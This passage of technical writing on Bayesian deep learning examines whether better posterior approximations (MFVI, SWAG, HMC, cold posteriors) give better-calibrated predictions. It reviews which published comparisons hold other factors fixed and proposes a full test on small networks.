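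MFVI on CIFAR-10 is a published example of the second row. In the HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues used the same network and the same 40,960 training images for every method, without augmentation. On clean test images, HMC was underconfident relative to the labels and MFVI was more confident than HMC, so the two errors largely cancelled.

A more accurate approximation would therefore probably have improved MFVI's accuracy (three points below HMC's) but made its predictions less confident than they should be. Without step 3, the study does not show whether missing correlations made MFVI's approximation too narrow. The result also applies only to clean CIFAR-10 images. On the Naval gap splits, for example, MFVI was severely overconfident.

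If the reference is itself overconfident, the next step is to keep the sampler and vary the model. Replacing single labels with several per image tests whether the likelihood is the cause. Trying priors that imply different functions, not just different weight scales, tests whether the prior is. Repeating the original analysis with augmentation shows whether augmentation makes it miscount the evidence. If the reference is calibrated on familiar inputs but not on shifted ones, the shift is the more likely cause, though a prior that is too narrow in directions where the training data don't vary would produce the same pattern.

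### Which published comparisons isolate the posterior

Few published comparisons hold everything else fixed, and those that do often lack a reference sampler or test outcomes.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Foong and colleagues, small regression networks | MFVI and dropout against HMC with the same prior | Measures the gap from the reference, not calibration on outcomes |
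| Odgers and colleagues, regression with basis functions | MFVI against the exact posterior | Linear model, no held-out outcomes |
| Daxberger and colleagues, full and diagonal covariance | Dependence near one solution | No reference sampler |
| SWAG and diagonal SWAG on ImageNet | Covariances along recent training steps | No reference sampler, and ECE has no sign |
| Izmailov and colleagues, HMC study | Several methods against HMC and test labels | No structured Gaussian |
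| VOGN and Noisy K-FAC | Nothing on its own | Different training algorithms |
| Wenzel and colleagues, cold posterior and single network | Temperature, within the sampled results | Separately tuned single network |
| Cheng and colleagues, seven methods | Temperature and prior family, approximately | Separate tuning and no reference sampler |

The first four comparisons are the best evidence on parameter dependence, and the HMC study is the best evidence on whether a better posterior is better calibrated, but no comparison in the table provides both kinds of evidence.

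Wenzel and colleagues changed several things at once when they compared the sampled posterior with a single network. Their sampler used a prior variance of 1 for each weight, while the single CIFAR-10 network used a penalty of 0.002, taken from a recipe tuned for test accuracy. If that penalty multiplies the sum of squared weights, it corresponds to a prior variance of 0.005, two hundred times smaller. For IMDB, they reported the single network's best test result over all epochs, which favours it. Their finding that a single network beats the posterior at T = 1 depends on these choices, but their finding that cooling improves the sampled posterior does not.

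Temperature also complicates VOGN's results. Wenzel and colleagues note that its developers weighted the KL penalty by 1/5 or 1/10 to allow for data augmentation, which made its posterior colder than the standard one. A cold diagonal method can look better calibrated than a structured method at a different temperature, even if the structured covariance is closer to the exact posterior.

The full test is feasible for small networks. Researchers test newer samplers on networks of about 700 weights, which have fewer than 250,000 distinct covariances. At that size, one could fit a full Gaussian around each of several solutions, delete its correlations, and compare every version with a long sampling run and with test outcomes.
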